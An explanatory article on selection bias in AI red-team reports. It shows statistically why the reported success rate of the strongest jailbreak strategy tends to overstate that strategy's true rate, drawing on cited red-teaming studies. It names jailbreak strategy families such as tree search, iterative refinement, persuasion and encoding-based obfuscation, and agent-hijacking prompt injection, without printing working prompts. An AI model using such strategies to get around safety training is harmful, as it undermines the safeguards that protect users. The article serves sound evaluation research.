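# Selection bias in red-team reports that highlight the strongest attack

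## How red teaming produces a success rate

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it to learn what harmful behaviour a real attacker could get out of it. Developers, government institutes and academic groups do this, mostly by sending a language model jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Red teaming began largely as a search for examples of failures, but it now also produces numbers, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that work. People use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard has helped.

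A red team usually tries several methods of attack, measures how often each succeeds, and often gives the most prominence to the highest success rate. Every measured rate is partly due to luck, and the method with the highest rate has usually had better luck than the others. Its rate therefore tends to overstate how often the method would succeed if the team ran it again. This is a form of selection bias, which arises when the team singles out the highest rate.

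### From goals to a count

An evaluation from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence shows the steps in order. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Red teaming starts with a list of goals, each of which is one harmful outcome that the red team tries to bring about. Papers also call a goal a base prompt, a behaviour, a scenario or, in Franco's case, an intent. Franco used 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm and 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 goals in each subcategory.

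Franco then chose four families of strategies, which are general ways of attacking that a red team can apply to many goals. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and writes variations of the promising ones. In iterative refinement, the attacker model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's last refusal, up to a fixed number of times. Persuasion rewrites the request once, without feedback, using techniques such as an appeal to authority. Static obfuscation disguises the request in one of six fixed ways, such as by encoding it. The attacker was an open-weight model without the usual refusals, so that refusals by the attacker itself would not lower the counts.

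An attempt is one attack on one goal, producing one response from the system. A judge then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Franco used models in two stages. During the attack, a fast scorer rated each response, and the attack used those ratings to steer its search and decide when to stop. Afterwards, five models, each from a different vendor, reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four called the response harmful. The panel was much stricter than the scorer, confirming only 15.5% of the refinement successes that the scorer had flagged against Opus 4.8.

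What remains is division. Franco divided confirmed successes by attempts, with these results:

| Strategy | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | no result |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
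| Static obfuscation | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | no result |

The two success rates have different denominators. Tree search has one entry per goal, although each search sends the target many prompts, so 8.52% is in effect a share of goals. Static obfuscation has six entries per goal, one for each disguise, so 0.17% is a share of attempts. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all fell on different goals, the share of goals would be about 1%, six times the figure in the table. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most papers count goals, even though "attack success rate" suggests a count of attacks. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and omit its computation from their published code.

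### What the rate is meant to estimate

The 8.52% figure comes from one list of goals, one version of a model, one attacker and one panel of judges. Readers usually want a broader figure, such as how often this strategy would succeed on harmful requests of this general kind. The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the true value that a measured rate is meant to estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask a red team to define its target quantity by specifying what counts as a success, what population the goals come from, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the information and resources available. The list of goals is then a sample from that population, and the judge only approximates the definition of success. Two groups' success rates are comparable only to the extent that their target quantities match.

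*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction for AI tests in general, between a model's performance on a test's fixed set of questions and its performance across the larger population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is harder to know, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result.

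The standard error expresses how different. It is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate. Suppose that a strategy succeeds with true probability *p*, and that the team tries it once on each of *n* goals drawn independently from the population. Each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the variance of such a score is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*, and the square root turns it back into the units of the rate:

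standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 20% and *n* = 100, this gives √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A strategy with a true success rate of 20% will therefore often score 16% or 24%, and about one time in twenty it will score below 12% or above 28%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many goals. Franco's lists are long enough to make the error small, about 0.3 percentage points for tree search against Opus 4.8.

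Many evaluations use too few prompts to measure a success rate precisely. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers test language models against attack and found that the common sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often cut these sets down further, to between 40 and 159 prompts, and in many cases say little about how they chose them. In the review's example, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) still uses only 100 trials per model, so a measured rate of 64% has an interval of 54.2% to 72.7%.

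One reason samples are small is that attacks can require a lot of computation. GCG, a widely used automated attack, takes 256,000 passes through the model per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small sample can still show that an attack works when the effect is large, and they cite work that did so with 50 prompts. Small samples are less reliable for close comparisons. Beyer and colleagues re-tested a published claim that OpenAI's o1 model both refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than its rivals, using only the public data and reading the counts off a chart. On 250 harmless prompts, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 222. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. They think the original claim still holds, but only because OpenAI also had larger internal datasets.

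The formula also does not account for new goals that differ from the old ones, and for that reason Beyer and colleagues expect the uncertainty about real-world use to be considerably larger. Nor does it account for errors by the judge, which do not shrink as the list of goals grows.

### Where selection enters

The measured success rate of a single strategy fixed in advance is as likely to be too high as too low, ignoring errors by the judge. But when a team ranks its strategies by measured rate and reports the top one in the summary, that rate is more likely to be too high. Franco's executive summary opens its findings with the strongest family's rate against each model: 8.8%, 8.5% and 5.0%. The full table appears a few pages later, but many readers will remember the first numbers.

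The harm is slight here because the standard errors are small. The ranking of the attacks is less certain than their rates. Against Opus 4.8, tree search led iterative refinement by 0.86 points, about 1.7 standard errors of that difference if the two sets of attempts are treated as independent, so a second run could plausibly reverse the order. The same summary highlights high rates in small parts of the data, including 45.6% for persuasion against Fable 5.1 on goals about psychological manipulation. Picking out rates from 55 subcategories is a second round of selection, based on far fewer goals. A rate of 45.6% has a standard error of 2 points in a subcategory of 599 goals and 9 points in one of 28.

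Government teams also highlight their strongest attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST worked with the UK AI Security Institute on attacks that hijack an AI agent through the data it reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the result as a rise in success rate from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The 70-point gap is far too wide to be luck, and the team measured the new attacks on tasks it had not used to develop them. The example shows how natural it is to quote the strongest attack, but it is not evidence that CAISI's figure is inflated.

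Chouldechova and colleagues include this practice in their list of the many things that papers call a success rate. One entry is the highest rate that any single strategy achieved on the prompts used to develop the strategies. The rate that the best strategy would achieve on new prompts is a different quantity, so they list it separately.

As a running example, suppose a red team tries each of twenty strategies once on the same 100 goals, for 2,000 attempts in all. Every strategy has a true success rate of 20%, but the team does not know this. It measures a rate for each strategy, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and its summary reports the highest rate, that of the "winner", as the system's weakness to the team's strongest attack. Because the strategies are equally effective, any amount by which the winner's measured rate exceeds 20% is due to chance.

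### Strategies that nobody counts

The size of the bias depends on how many strategies were tried. In the running example that number is known to be twenty, but in real campaigns it is seldom so clear. Even Franco's well-documented evaluation can be counted in more than one way. It has four families of strategies, or nine strategies if each of the six disguises counts separately. Each strategy could also have had five different success rates, depending on how many of the five judges had to agree. Franco applied the four-vote rule throughout and kept the individual verdicts, so the other rates can be computed. A team that tried several rules and kept the one with the most striking result would in effect have tried more strategies than it reported.

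The wording of prompts and the technical setup around them add more options. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several configurations that a careful researcher might have chosen in good faith, varying settings such as the template that wraps the user's message and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of goals, but on 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so some of the 14-point spread may be chance. Even so, someone who tried all the configurations and reported only the 85% would be selecting the strongest result.

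Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects the success rate. In tests on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the rate at which refusal decisions flipped between runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. Rerunning an evaluation with a new random seed, perhaps after a crash, therefore gives a slightly different rate, and a team that keeps the higher one has made a selection it may not think to record. The choice of judge can change the rate even more. Across more than five million responses, Beyer and colleagues found that two common judge models differed by up to 25 percentage points on particular attacks.

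Red teamers also have to decide when to stop. Franco gave up the refinement campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost, and the one against Fable 5 covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories. Those decisions are on record, and cost has no obvious connection with the results. But stopping once an attack looks strong enough tends to inflate the success rate, because the count is more likely to end after a lucky run. Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report an attack at a single budget setting, typically the one that gives the highest success rate the available resources allow.

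Attack strategies are even harder to count when the red teamers are human. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, borrowing and adapting ideas as they went. There is no obvious point at which a reworded attack becomes a new strategy. Readers can rarely reconstruct the number afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with published success rates are often impossible to correct unless the team logged its work in great detail, and they had to rerun the experiments for their own case study.

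## What the best attack's figure can mean

Suppose the winning strategy in the running example succeeded on 28 of the 100 goals, and the red team reports a 28% success rate for its strongest attack. Whether that figure is too high or too low depends on what it is meant to estimate, and it can be too high for one purpose and much too low for another. Some readers will take it as a forecast of how often this strategy will work in future. Others will take it as the share of harmful requests that the team could get past the system's defences, or as a ceiling on what any attacker could do.

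### Three target quantities

The strategy rate is the probability that a specific strategy succeeds on a new goal from the same population as the test goals. In the running example, it is 20% for every strategy, including the winner. A developer needs this figure to predict how well a particular jailbreak would work if it became public.

The union rate is the probability that at least one of the strategies the team tried succeeds on such a goal. A red team estimates it by counting the goals that any of its strategies broke. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for AI agents that use tools, sometimes scores a collection of attacks this way to model an attacker who uses the best attack for each task.

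The worst-case rate is the highest rate that any attack allowed by the threat model could reach. A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a security claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who could rewrite the model's weights would defeat any defence.

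In symbols, for a goal *g* drawn at random from the population:

strategy rate of *s* = P(*s* succeeds on *g*)

union rate = P(at least one of the strategies tried succeeds on *g*)

worst-case rate = the maximum, over all allowed attacks *a*, of P(*a* succeeds on *g*)

If the threat model lets the attacker try every strategy on each goal and keep whatever works, that whole procedure counts as one attack, so the worst-case rate is at least as high as the union rate. An attacker who gets only one attempt per goal may be unable to reach the union rate.

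Different papers often use the same name for different ones of these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, while the paper that introduced the attack tool GPTFuzzer uses it for the highest rate of any single prompt template. Sometimes the name is just "attack success rate". *Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tests seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs of a task and a harmful goal. Its success rate is the share of pairs on which at least one template works. If each template worked on a different 13 pairs, this rate would be 70%, although only 10% of the 910 attempts had succeeded.

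### Three strategies on ten goals

A small example shows how the quantities come apart. A team tries three strategies once on each of ten goals:

| Strategy | Goals broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 3, 4 | 20% |
| C | 5 | 10% |
| At least one of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

Strategy A has the highest measured success rate, at 30%, but its true rate is probably lower. With ten goals, a strategy whose true rate is 20% has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points, so three equally good strategies could easily produce this table.

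The upward tendency holds for any number of strategies, and the proof is short. Take the strategy with the highest true rate, whichever it is. Over many repetitions of the whole test, its measured rate averages out to its true rate. In every repetition, the winner's measured rate is at least as high, because the winner is by definition the strategy that measured highest. So the winner's measured rate must average at least the highest true rate. The winner's own true rate cannot exceed that maximum, and it will be lower whenever luck has put a weaker strategy on top. Therefore:

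average measured rate of the winner ≥ highest true rate among the strategies tried ≥ true rate of the winner

The union rate is 50%, less than the 60% sum of the three rates, because A and B both broke goal 3. Calculating it does not involve selecting the strongest strategy, so it does not have the same upward bias if the team did not develop the strategies on these ten goals. But adding strategies can raise the union rate and never lower it, so the figure means little without a list of the strategies the team tried.

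How far the union rate exceeds the best single rate depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on software for testing image classifiers, describes the extreme case. If each of *n* attacks fools the model on a different one of *n* examples, the best attack scores 1/*n* while the union is 100%. In the running example, the union rate is 20% if all twenty strategies work on the same goals, and about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰) if they succeed independently. A reported 28% could therefore be somewhat above the union rate or far below it.

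The table gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Goals 6 to 10 may be safe against every allowed attack, or a fourth strategy that nobody thought of might break them all. Testing on more goals does not settle this. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that a measured success rate converges on the system's vulnerability to the fixed family of attacks in the evaluation. The strategies a team tries are a subset of those an attacker could use, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. So even a perfectly measured best rate either equals the worst-case rate or is lower than it.

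The strongest attack's success rate can be far below the worst case. In CAISI's agent tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, at least 70 points below the worst case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

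Red teams can seldom tell how far their strongest attack is from the worst case. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but finding the worst case means searching every allowed input, which is usually infeasible. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a study of image classifiers, observes that even existing combinations of many attacks come with no evidence that they are close to optimal. Researchers can at least define the allowed attacks on image classifiers precisely, for instance as all changes to an image below a certain size. Attacks on language models have no equally natural limit, and *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the security problems of these models are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate.

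### Would a real attacker not use the strongest attack?

Many red teamers would defend the headline figure because real attackers also use the strongest attack they have. Goodfellow makes this argument against papers that list many attacks and stress how few of them work. In his hypothetical table, three attacks have success rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. Their average is 38%, but an attacker would use the one that almost always works. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want researchers to publish the results of every configuration they test. They call this defence the strongest argument against their view and agree that the maximum is worth reporting.

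Attackers do want the most effective strategy, as the defence says, but they benefit only from its true success rate. Someone who copies the winner from the running example and uses it on new goals will succeed about 20% of the time, not 28%. Goodfellow noticed a related problem with models whose output varies at random. An attacker who tries several inputs and reuses the best one may do worse than expected, because the model responds differently the next time. He suggests choosing the input with the best average over repeated trials. Attackers also have to identify the best strategy from their own limited trials, and they may choose wrongly.

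The defence also assumes that an attacker picks one strategy and uses it for everything. Many attackers can switch strategies when one fails, and can invent new ones. People who jailbreak a chatbot see each response, so they know when to stop. For such attackers the union rate or the worst-case rate is more relevant, and the winner's rate may understate their success even if the team has measured it perfectly.

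Maple and colleagues give this as their main reply, and their experiments support it. They ran PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another, on 100 goals with three different instruction templates. Against Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of goals after three rounds, and at least one template succeeded on 88%. They also tested 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the model a code and sends the request in it. The best configuration broke 81% of goals on Mistral-7B and 17% on Llama-3.1-8B. Counting every goal broken by any configuration raised these figures to 100% and 43%. Some of these gains may come from having more attempts, since repeating the best configuration 36 times would also have broken more goals.

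However, they treat the highest measured rate as the correct summary of the strongest configuration, without dealing with luck. In the coded attack on Mistral-7B, the two leading configurations scored 81% and 80%, so a difference of one goal in 100 decided which was "best". The 81% figure is a correct record of what happened, but the configuration would likely score a little lower on new goals.

How much an attacker can search depends on the setting. Goodfellow mentions that some services ban accounts for suspicious behaviour, and that some attackers have little time or do not know in advance which input they will have to alter. These obstacles matter less to an attacker who has a copy of the model and can do all the searching in private, then send the target only the version that worked.

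The inflated figure is a poor safety margin for attacks the team missed, because the inflation is unrelated to what the team missed. It is largest when the team tests few goals, so the least careful evaluations would get the widest margins. It is also small compared with shortfalls like the one CAISI found.

Defenders of highlighting the strongest attack are right that red teams should search for it and report its result separately, not only as part of an average. But its measured success rate needs a correction, or a new measurement, before it can serve as a forecast. A reader worried about persistent attackers also needs the union rate, the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, and should treat it as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve with more strategies.

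### Proving that a failure is possible

A red team does not need a success rate to show that a system can give out dangerous instructions. One instance is enough if the team can reproduce it and confirm that the instructions are real. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates, because its purpose is to find examples, not to measure how common they are.

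Selecting the strongest attack does not weaken it as proof that a failure is possible. If a team makes 10,000 attempts and publishes only the one that succeeded, that success still shows the model can fail, provided it is genuine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines ε as the probability that the procedure would report a reproduced success for a model that cannot produce the output. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A long search gives the judge more opportunities to make a mistake, so the team has to check the success again after finding it.

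The same success is very weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. Even if the team made only one attempt, on a goal chosen at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. If the team searched first and did not record how many attempts it made, no rate can be calculated. A developer who wants to fix a specific flaw may not need a rate, but someone who wants to know whether a new safeguard has halved the number of successful attacks needs comparable rates from before and after it was introduced.

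### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The target quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its target. In their medical example of the first condition, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% on the old treatment survive for three. These figures do not show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

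Comparisons of red-team results can fail in the same way when one rate counts goals and another counts responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported four cases of harmful output on 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. If only one response was harmful in each of the four cases, the share of harmful responses was 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%, and if all five were, it was 1.2%. The card does not give the number of harmful responses. A rival's rate per response could therefore look better or worse than Anthropic's figure merely because the units differ.

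Even with matching targets, the measurements can be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They found that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Judges can also distort a comparison. In a worked example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured rates average 46% and 60%.

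Reporting only the highest measured rate can violate both conditions. The best true rate among twenty strategies is a different target from the best among five, and the highest measured rate tends to overshoot its target by more when more strategies were tried. Suppose one team tries twenty strategies on one system and another team tries five on a second system, with the same number of goals, and every strategy has a true rate of 20%. If the chance errors are independent, each of the 25 strategies is equally likely to have the highest measured rate. Ignoring ties, the system tested with twenty strategies will therefore look more vulnerable four times out of five, although the two are equally safe.

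## How far the winning strategy's rate is inflated

On average, the winning strategy's measured success rate is higher than its true rate, by an amount that can be calculated with simple statistics. This excess grows with the number of strategies tried, shrinks with the number of goals tested, and is smaller when the strategies' true rates differ.

### An idea from oil auctions

In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won nearly every drilling lease it bid on at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, then a researcher at the company, told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that the company's first attempt to correct the problem went too far. Geologists, geophysicists and researchers each cut the company's figures without knowing about the others' cuts, and it then bid so low that it bought nothing.

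Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their explanation in 1971 and named it the winner's curse. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, some estimates are too high and others too low, even if they are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. More competitors make the overvaluation worse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, quotes the engineers as saying that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill."

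Thaler also describes an experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth. The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, while another, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the companies would have made profits. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 large bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

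A bidder can also suffer a milder form of the winner's curse, in which the tract makes a profit but a smaller one than expected. Similarly, the winning strategy in a red-team report may be strong but still work less often than its measured rate suggests.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. A red team that picks its strongest attack by measured success rate should therefore expect that rate to overstate the attack's true success rate on average.

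### Why the highest estimate is too high

On average, the winner's measured rate is at least the highest true rate, because the winner always measures at least as high as the strategy that is truly best. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares the two strategies' errors, meaning measured rate minus true rate. The winner's true rate is no higher than the best strategy's, so its error is at least as large in every repetition of the test.

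Selecting the higher of two measured rates inflates the result even when both strategies are equally effective. For example, two strategies might each have a true rate of 20% and be equally likely to measure 16% or 24%. If their errors are independent, at least one will measure 24% three times out of four, and both will measure 16% the rest of the time. The higher measurement therefore averages 22%, two percentage points above the true rate.

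The general argument assumes unbiased measurement, but it does not require independent errors or large samples. If the measurements are biased, picking the highest result can also favor strategies whose bias is upward, and the excess may remain even with more data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a refugee placement program in which no rule for assigning refugees to cities could beat random assignment. A common method, which uses a statistical model both to choose the rule and to evaluate it, produced estimated employment gains of around 60%.

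### The running example solved

In the running example, each of the twenty measured rates varies around 20% with a standard error of 4 points, and the distribution is close to the normal bell curve. The average excess, or bias, is therefore the standard error *s* multiplied by the expected maximum of *m* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where *m* is the number of strategies:

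average bias = *s* × *e*(*m*)

The largest of *m* draws is below a given value only if all of them are, so the probability of this is the probability for a single draw raised to the power *m*. *e*(*m*) is the average of the resulting distribution. It is 0.56 for two strategies, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for 100.

With twenty strategies, the bias is 4 × 1.87, or about 7.5 points, so the winner's measured rate averages about 27.5% when the true rate is 20%. Using the exact binomial distribution instead of the normal curve gives almost the same average, 27.7%. The winner's measured rate falls between 24% and 32% in about 95% of repetitions, and is 28% or more in half of them. A reported 28% is therefore an ordinary result for twenty equally good strategies. The winner's measured rate would be 20% or less only about once in 100,000 repetitions.

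The table gives the average bias in percentage points for other numbers of strategies and goals, again with a true rate of 20% throughout:

| Goals per strategy | 2 strategies | 5 strategies | 20 strategies | 100 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Using four times as many goals halves the bias. Once a team has tried more than a few strategies, the bias grows slowly with each additional one, and going from five strategies to about sixty doubles it. A reader who knows only roughly how many strategies a team tried can therefore make a useful estimate of the bias. The shortcut √(2 ln *m*), which textbooks often give for *e*(*m*), is too high for values of *m* this small. For four strategies it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03.

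The table also shows that the bias grows when a fixed number of attempts is split among more strategies. With 2,000 attempts, the bias is 2.3 points if a team tries five strategies on 400 goals each, and 7.5 points if it tries twenty strategies on 100 goals each. With 100 strategies on 20 goals each, the bias would exceed 20 points. Trying many strategies is a sensible way to find a strong attack, but the same attempts then give a poor measurement of how strong it is.

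### When some strategies really are better

Identical strategies are the worst case for a given standard error. Suppose instead that the true rates vary around 20% with standard deviation *t*. The measured rates then spread more widely than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *t*²), and the winner's measured rate is on average √(*s*² + *t*²) × *e*(*m*) above 20%. Only part of that lead is luck. If both the true rates and the errors follow normal distributions, chance accounts for a share *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of it, which is the share of the total variance that comes from chance. Multiplying the lead by this share gives:

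average bias = *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²) × *e*(*m*)

With *s* = 4, *t* = 5 and twenty strategies, the bias is 16/√41 × 1.87, or about 4.7 points. It rises to 6.7 points if *t* is 2 and falls to 2.8 if *t* is 10. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same formula for systems that rewrite their own prompts and keep the version that scores best. The remaining share of the lead, *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²), is real, and shrinkage uses it to correct the winner's rate.

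With *t* = 5, the winner's measured rate averages 32.0%, while its true rate averages 27.3% and the best true rate among the twenty strategies averages 29.3%. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes between comparing the measured rate with the best true rate and comparing it with the winner's own true rate. Here the measured rate is too high by less than 3 points in the first comparison and by 4.7 in the second. The difference of about 2 points, called regret, is what a team loses by sometimes picking the wrong strategy. Readers need the smaller correction to estimate how dangerous the best of these attacks is, and the larger one to forecast the success rate of the specific attack in the report.

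The winning strategy's measured rate is inflated only slightly when its true rate is far above the others. If it would win whatever the chance errors, reporting the winner is the same as reporting a strategy fixed in advance, and the measured rate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. An error in the simulation made the bias shrink too quickly as the spacing grew, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. The bias is 0.85 standard errors when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. With a standard error of 4 points, the bias would be about 2.2 points for strategies with true rates of 16%, 20% and 24%, and about 0.3 points for strategies at 8%, 20% and 32%.

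When a report compares many strategies, the best one has to beat the luckiest of the others, which takes a much larger advantage than beating their average. Suppose one strategy has a true rate of 30% and nineteen others have 20%, with 100 goals each. The highest measured rate among the nineteen will average more than 27%, so the better strategy loses roughly three times in ten, and the bias is still around 4 points. If its true rate were 50%, it would practically always win and the bias would disappear. Testing on more goals also reduces the bias. In Franco's test of Opus 4.8, where tree search measured 0.86 points above iterative refinement, choosing the higher of those two could have added at most about 0.2 points to the winner's rate.

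Two tests of GEPA, a tool that has a language model rewrite a prompt and keeps the best-scoring version, show how to compare a winner's gain with the gain expected from chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that the selected version gained 1.3 points over the original prompt on 100 questions from the HotpotQA question-answering test. If none of the nine candidates were really better than the original, the best would still typically gain 2.6 points by chance, so the result is weak evidence of any improvement. On a mathematics test, the best of three candidates gained 6.0 points, compared with a typical chance gain of 1.9, and it gained 4.4 points on separate questions. The simple formula gives similar chance gains of 2.7 and 2.0 points.

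### When successes are rare

The bias in percentage points is smaller for rare successes, because the standard error is smaller. But it is larger in proportion to the true rate. Dividing the bias for equally good strategies by the true rate *p* gives, when *p* is small:

relative bias ≈ *e*(*m*) / √(expected number of successes per strategy)

In the running example, each strategy has 20 expected successes, and the winner's rate is on average between a third and two fifths too high. Suppose instead that the system is well defended and all twenty strategies have a true rate of 1%, or one expected success each in 100 attempts. The exact binomial calculation gives an average of about 3.2% for the best strategy, about three times the true rate. In four out of five repetitions, at least one strategy succeeds three times or more.

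The normal approximation gives 2.9% here, which is slightly too low because counts this small have a long upper tail. Using the binomial distribution directly is better when the expected number of successes is below about ten. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, the winning strategy's average measured rate falls to about 1.6%, still more than 1.5 times the true rate.

This inflation matters most for the systems with the best safeguards. If a developer reduces the true success rate of attacks from 20% to 1% and keeps the same test, the winning strategy's measured rate will fall from about 27.7% to 3.2%. A reader comparing the measured rates would see roughly a ninefold improvement, when the real one is twentyfold.

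### Strategies tried on the same goals

Red teams usually try all their strategies on the same goals, and some goals are easier than others. If the goals happen to include many easy ones, every strategy's measured rate will be too high. The strategies' errors are therefore positively correlated, which reduces the selection bias.

If the two strategies in the example always have the same measured rate, either 16% or 24%, the higher rate still averages 20%, so choosing it causes no inflation. Smith and Winkler use a similar example to argue that positive correlation generally reduces the disappointment and negative correlation increases it.

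More generally, each strategy's error consists of a part that all the strategies share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every rate equally, so it cannot affect which strategy wins, and over many repetitions it averages zero. Only the separate parts produce selection bias. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ* and the true rates are equal, the formula becomes:

average bias = *s* × √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*(*m*)

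With a correlation of 0.5, the bias in the running example falls from 7.5 to 5.3 points, about what six or seven independent strategies would give. At 0.8 it falls to 3.3 points, the same as for three independent strategies. Statisticians sometimes call this equivalent number of independent strategies the effective number. A list of twenty attacks that mostly reword one idea may have an effective number much lower than twenty.

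The correlation depends on how much the goals vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of the goals are immune and each strategy has an independent 40% chance of breaking each of the others. The overall success rate is still 20%, but the correlation is 0.25 and the bias is 6.5 points. In the extreme case, every strategy breaks the same fifth of the goals and no others, so they all tie. Overlap between attacks therefore lowers the selection bias as well as the union rate.

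Hu and Tang measured this split for prompts that a model had rewritten. They found that 44% to 60% of the error variance in a prompt's measured gain was specific to that prompt, and the rest was shared by all the candidates. With the same split, the bias in the running example would be 5.0 to 5.8 points. This range is only a rough guide for red teaming, because Hu and Tang compared every candidate with the same original prompt, so the candidates also shared that prompt's error.

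Even if the strategies' results are correlated, a list with too many easy goals inflates every strategy's rate. Trying more strategies on the same list will not reveal the problem.

A team that has kept the result of every attempt can estimate the bias without assuming how strongly the results are correlated. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for prompts that classify text. They used a bootstrap, repeatedly redrawing the test examples at random with repeats allowed, and applied each draw to every prompt to preserve any correlation. In each draw, they subtracted each prompt's original gain from its new one, leaving only chance variation, and recorded the largest difference. The average over 4,000 draws estimates the gain that the best prompt would show if none were really better. On one benchmark, the best of 36 prompts had gained 1.9 percentage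 points, less than the 2.7 expected by chance.

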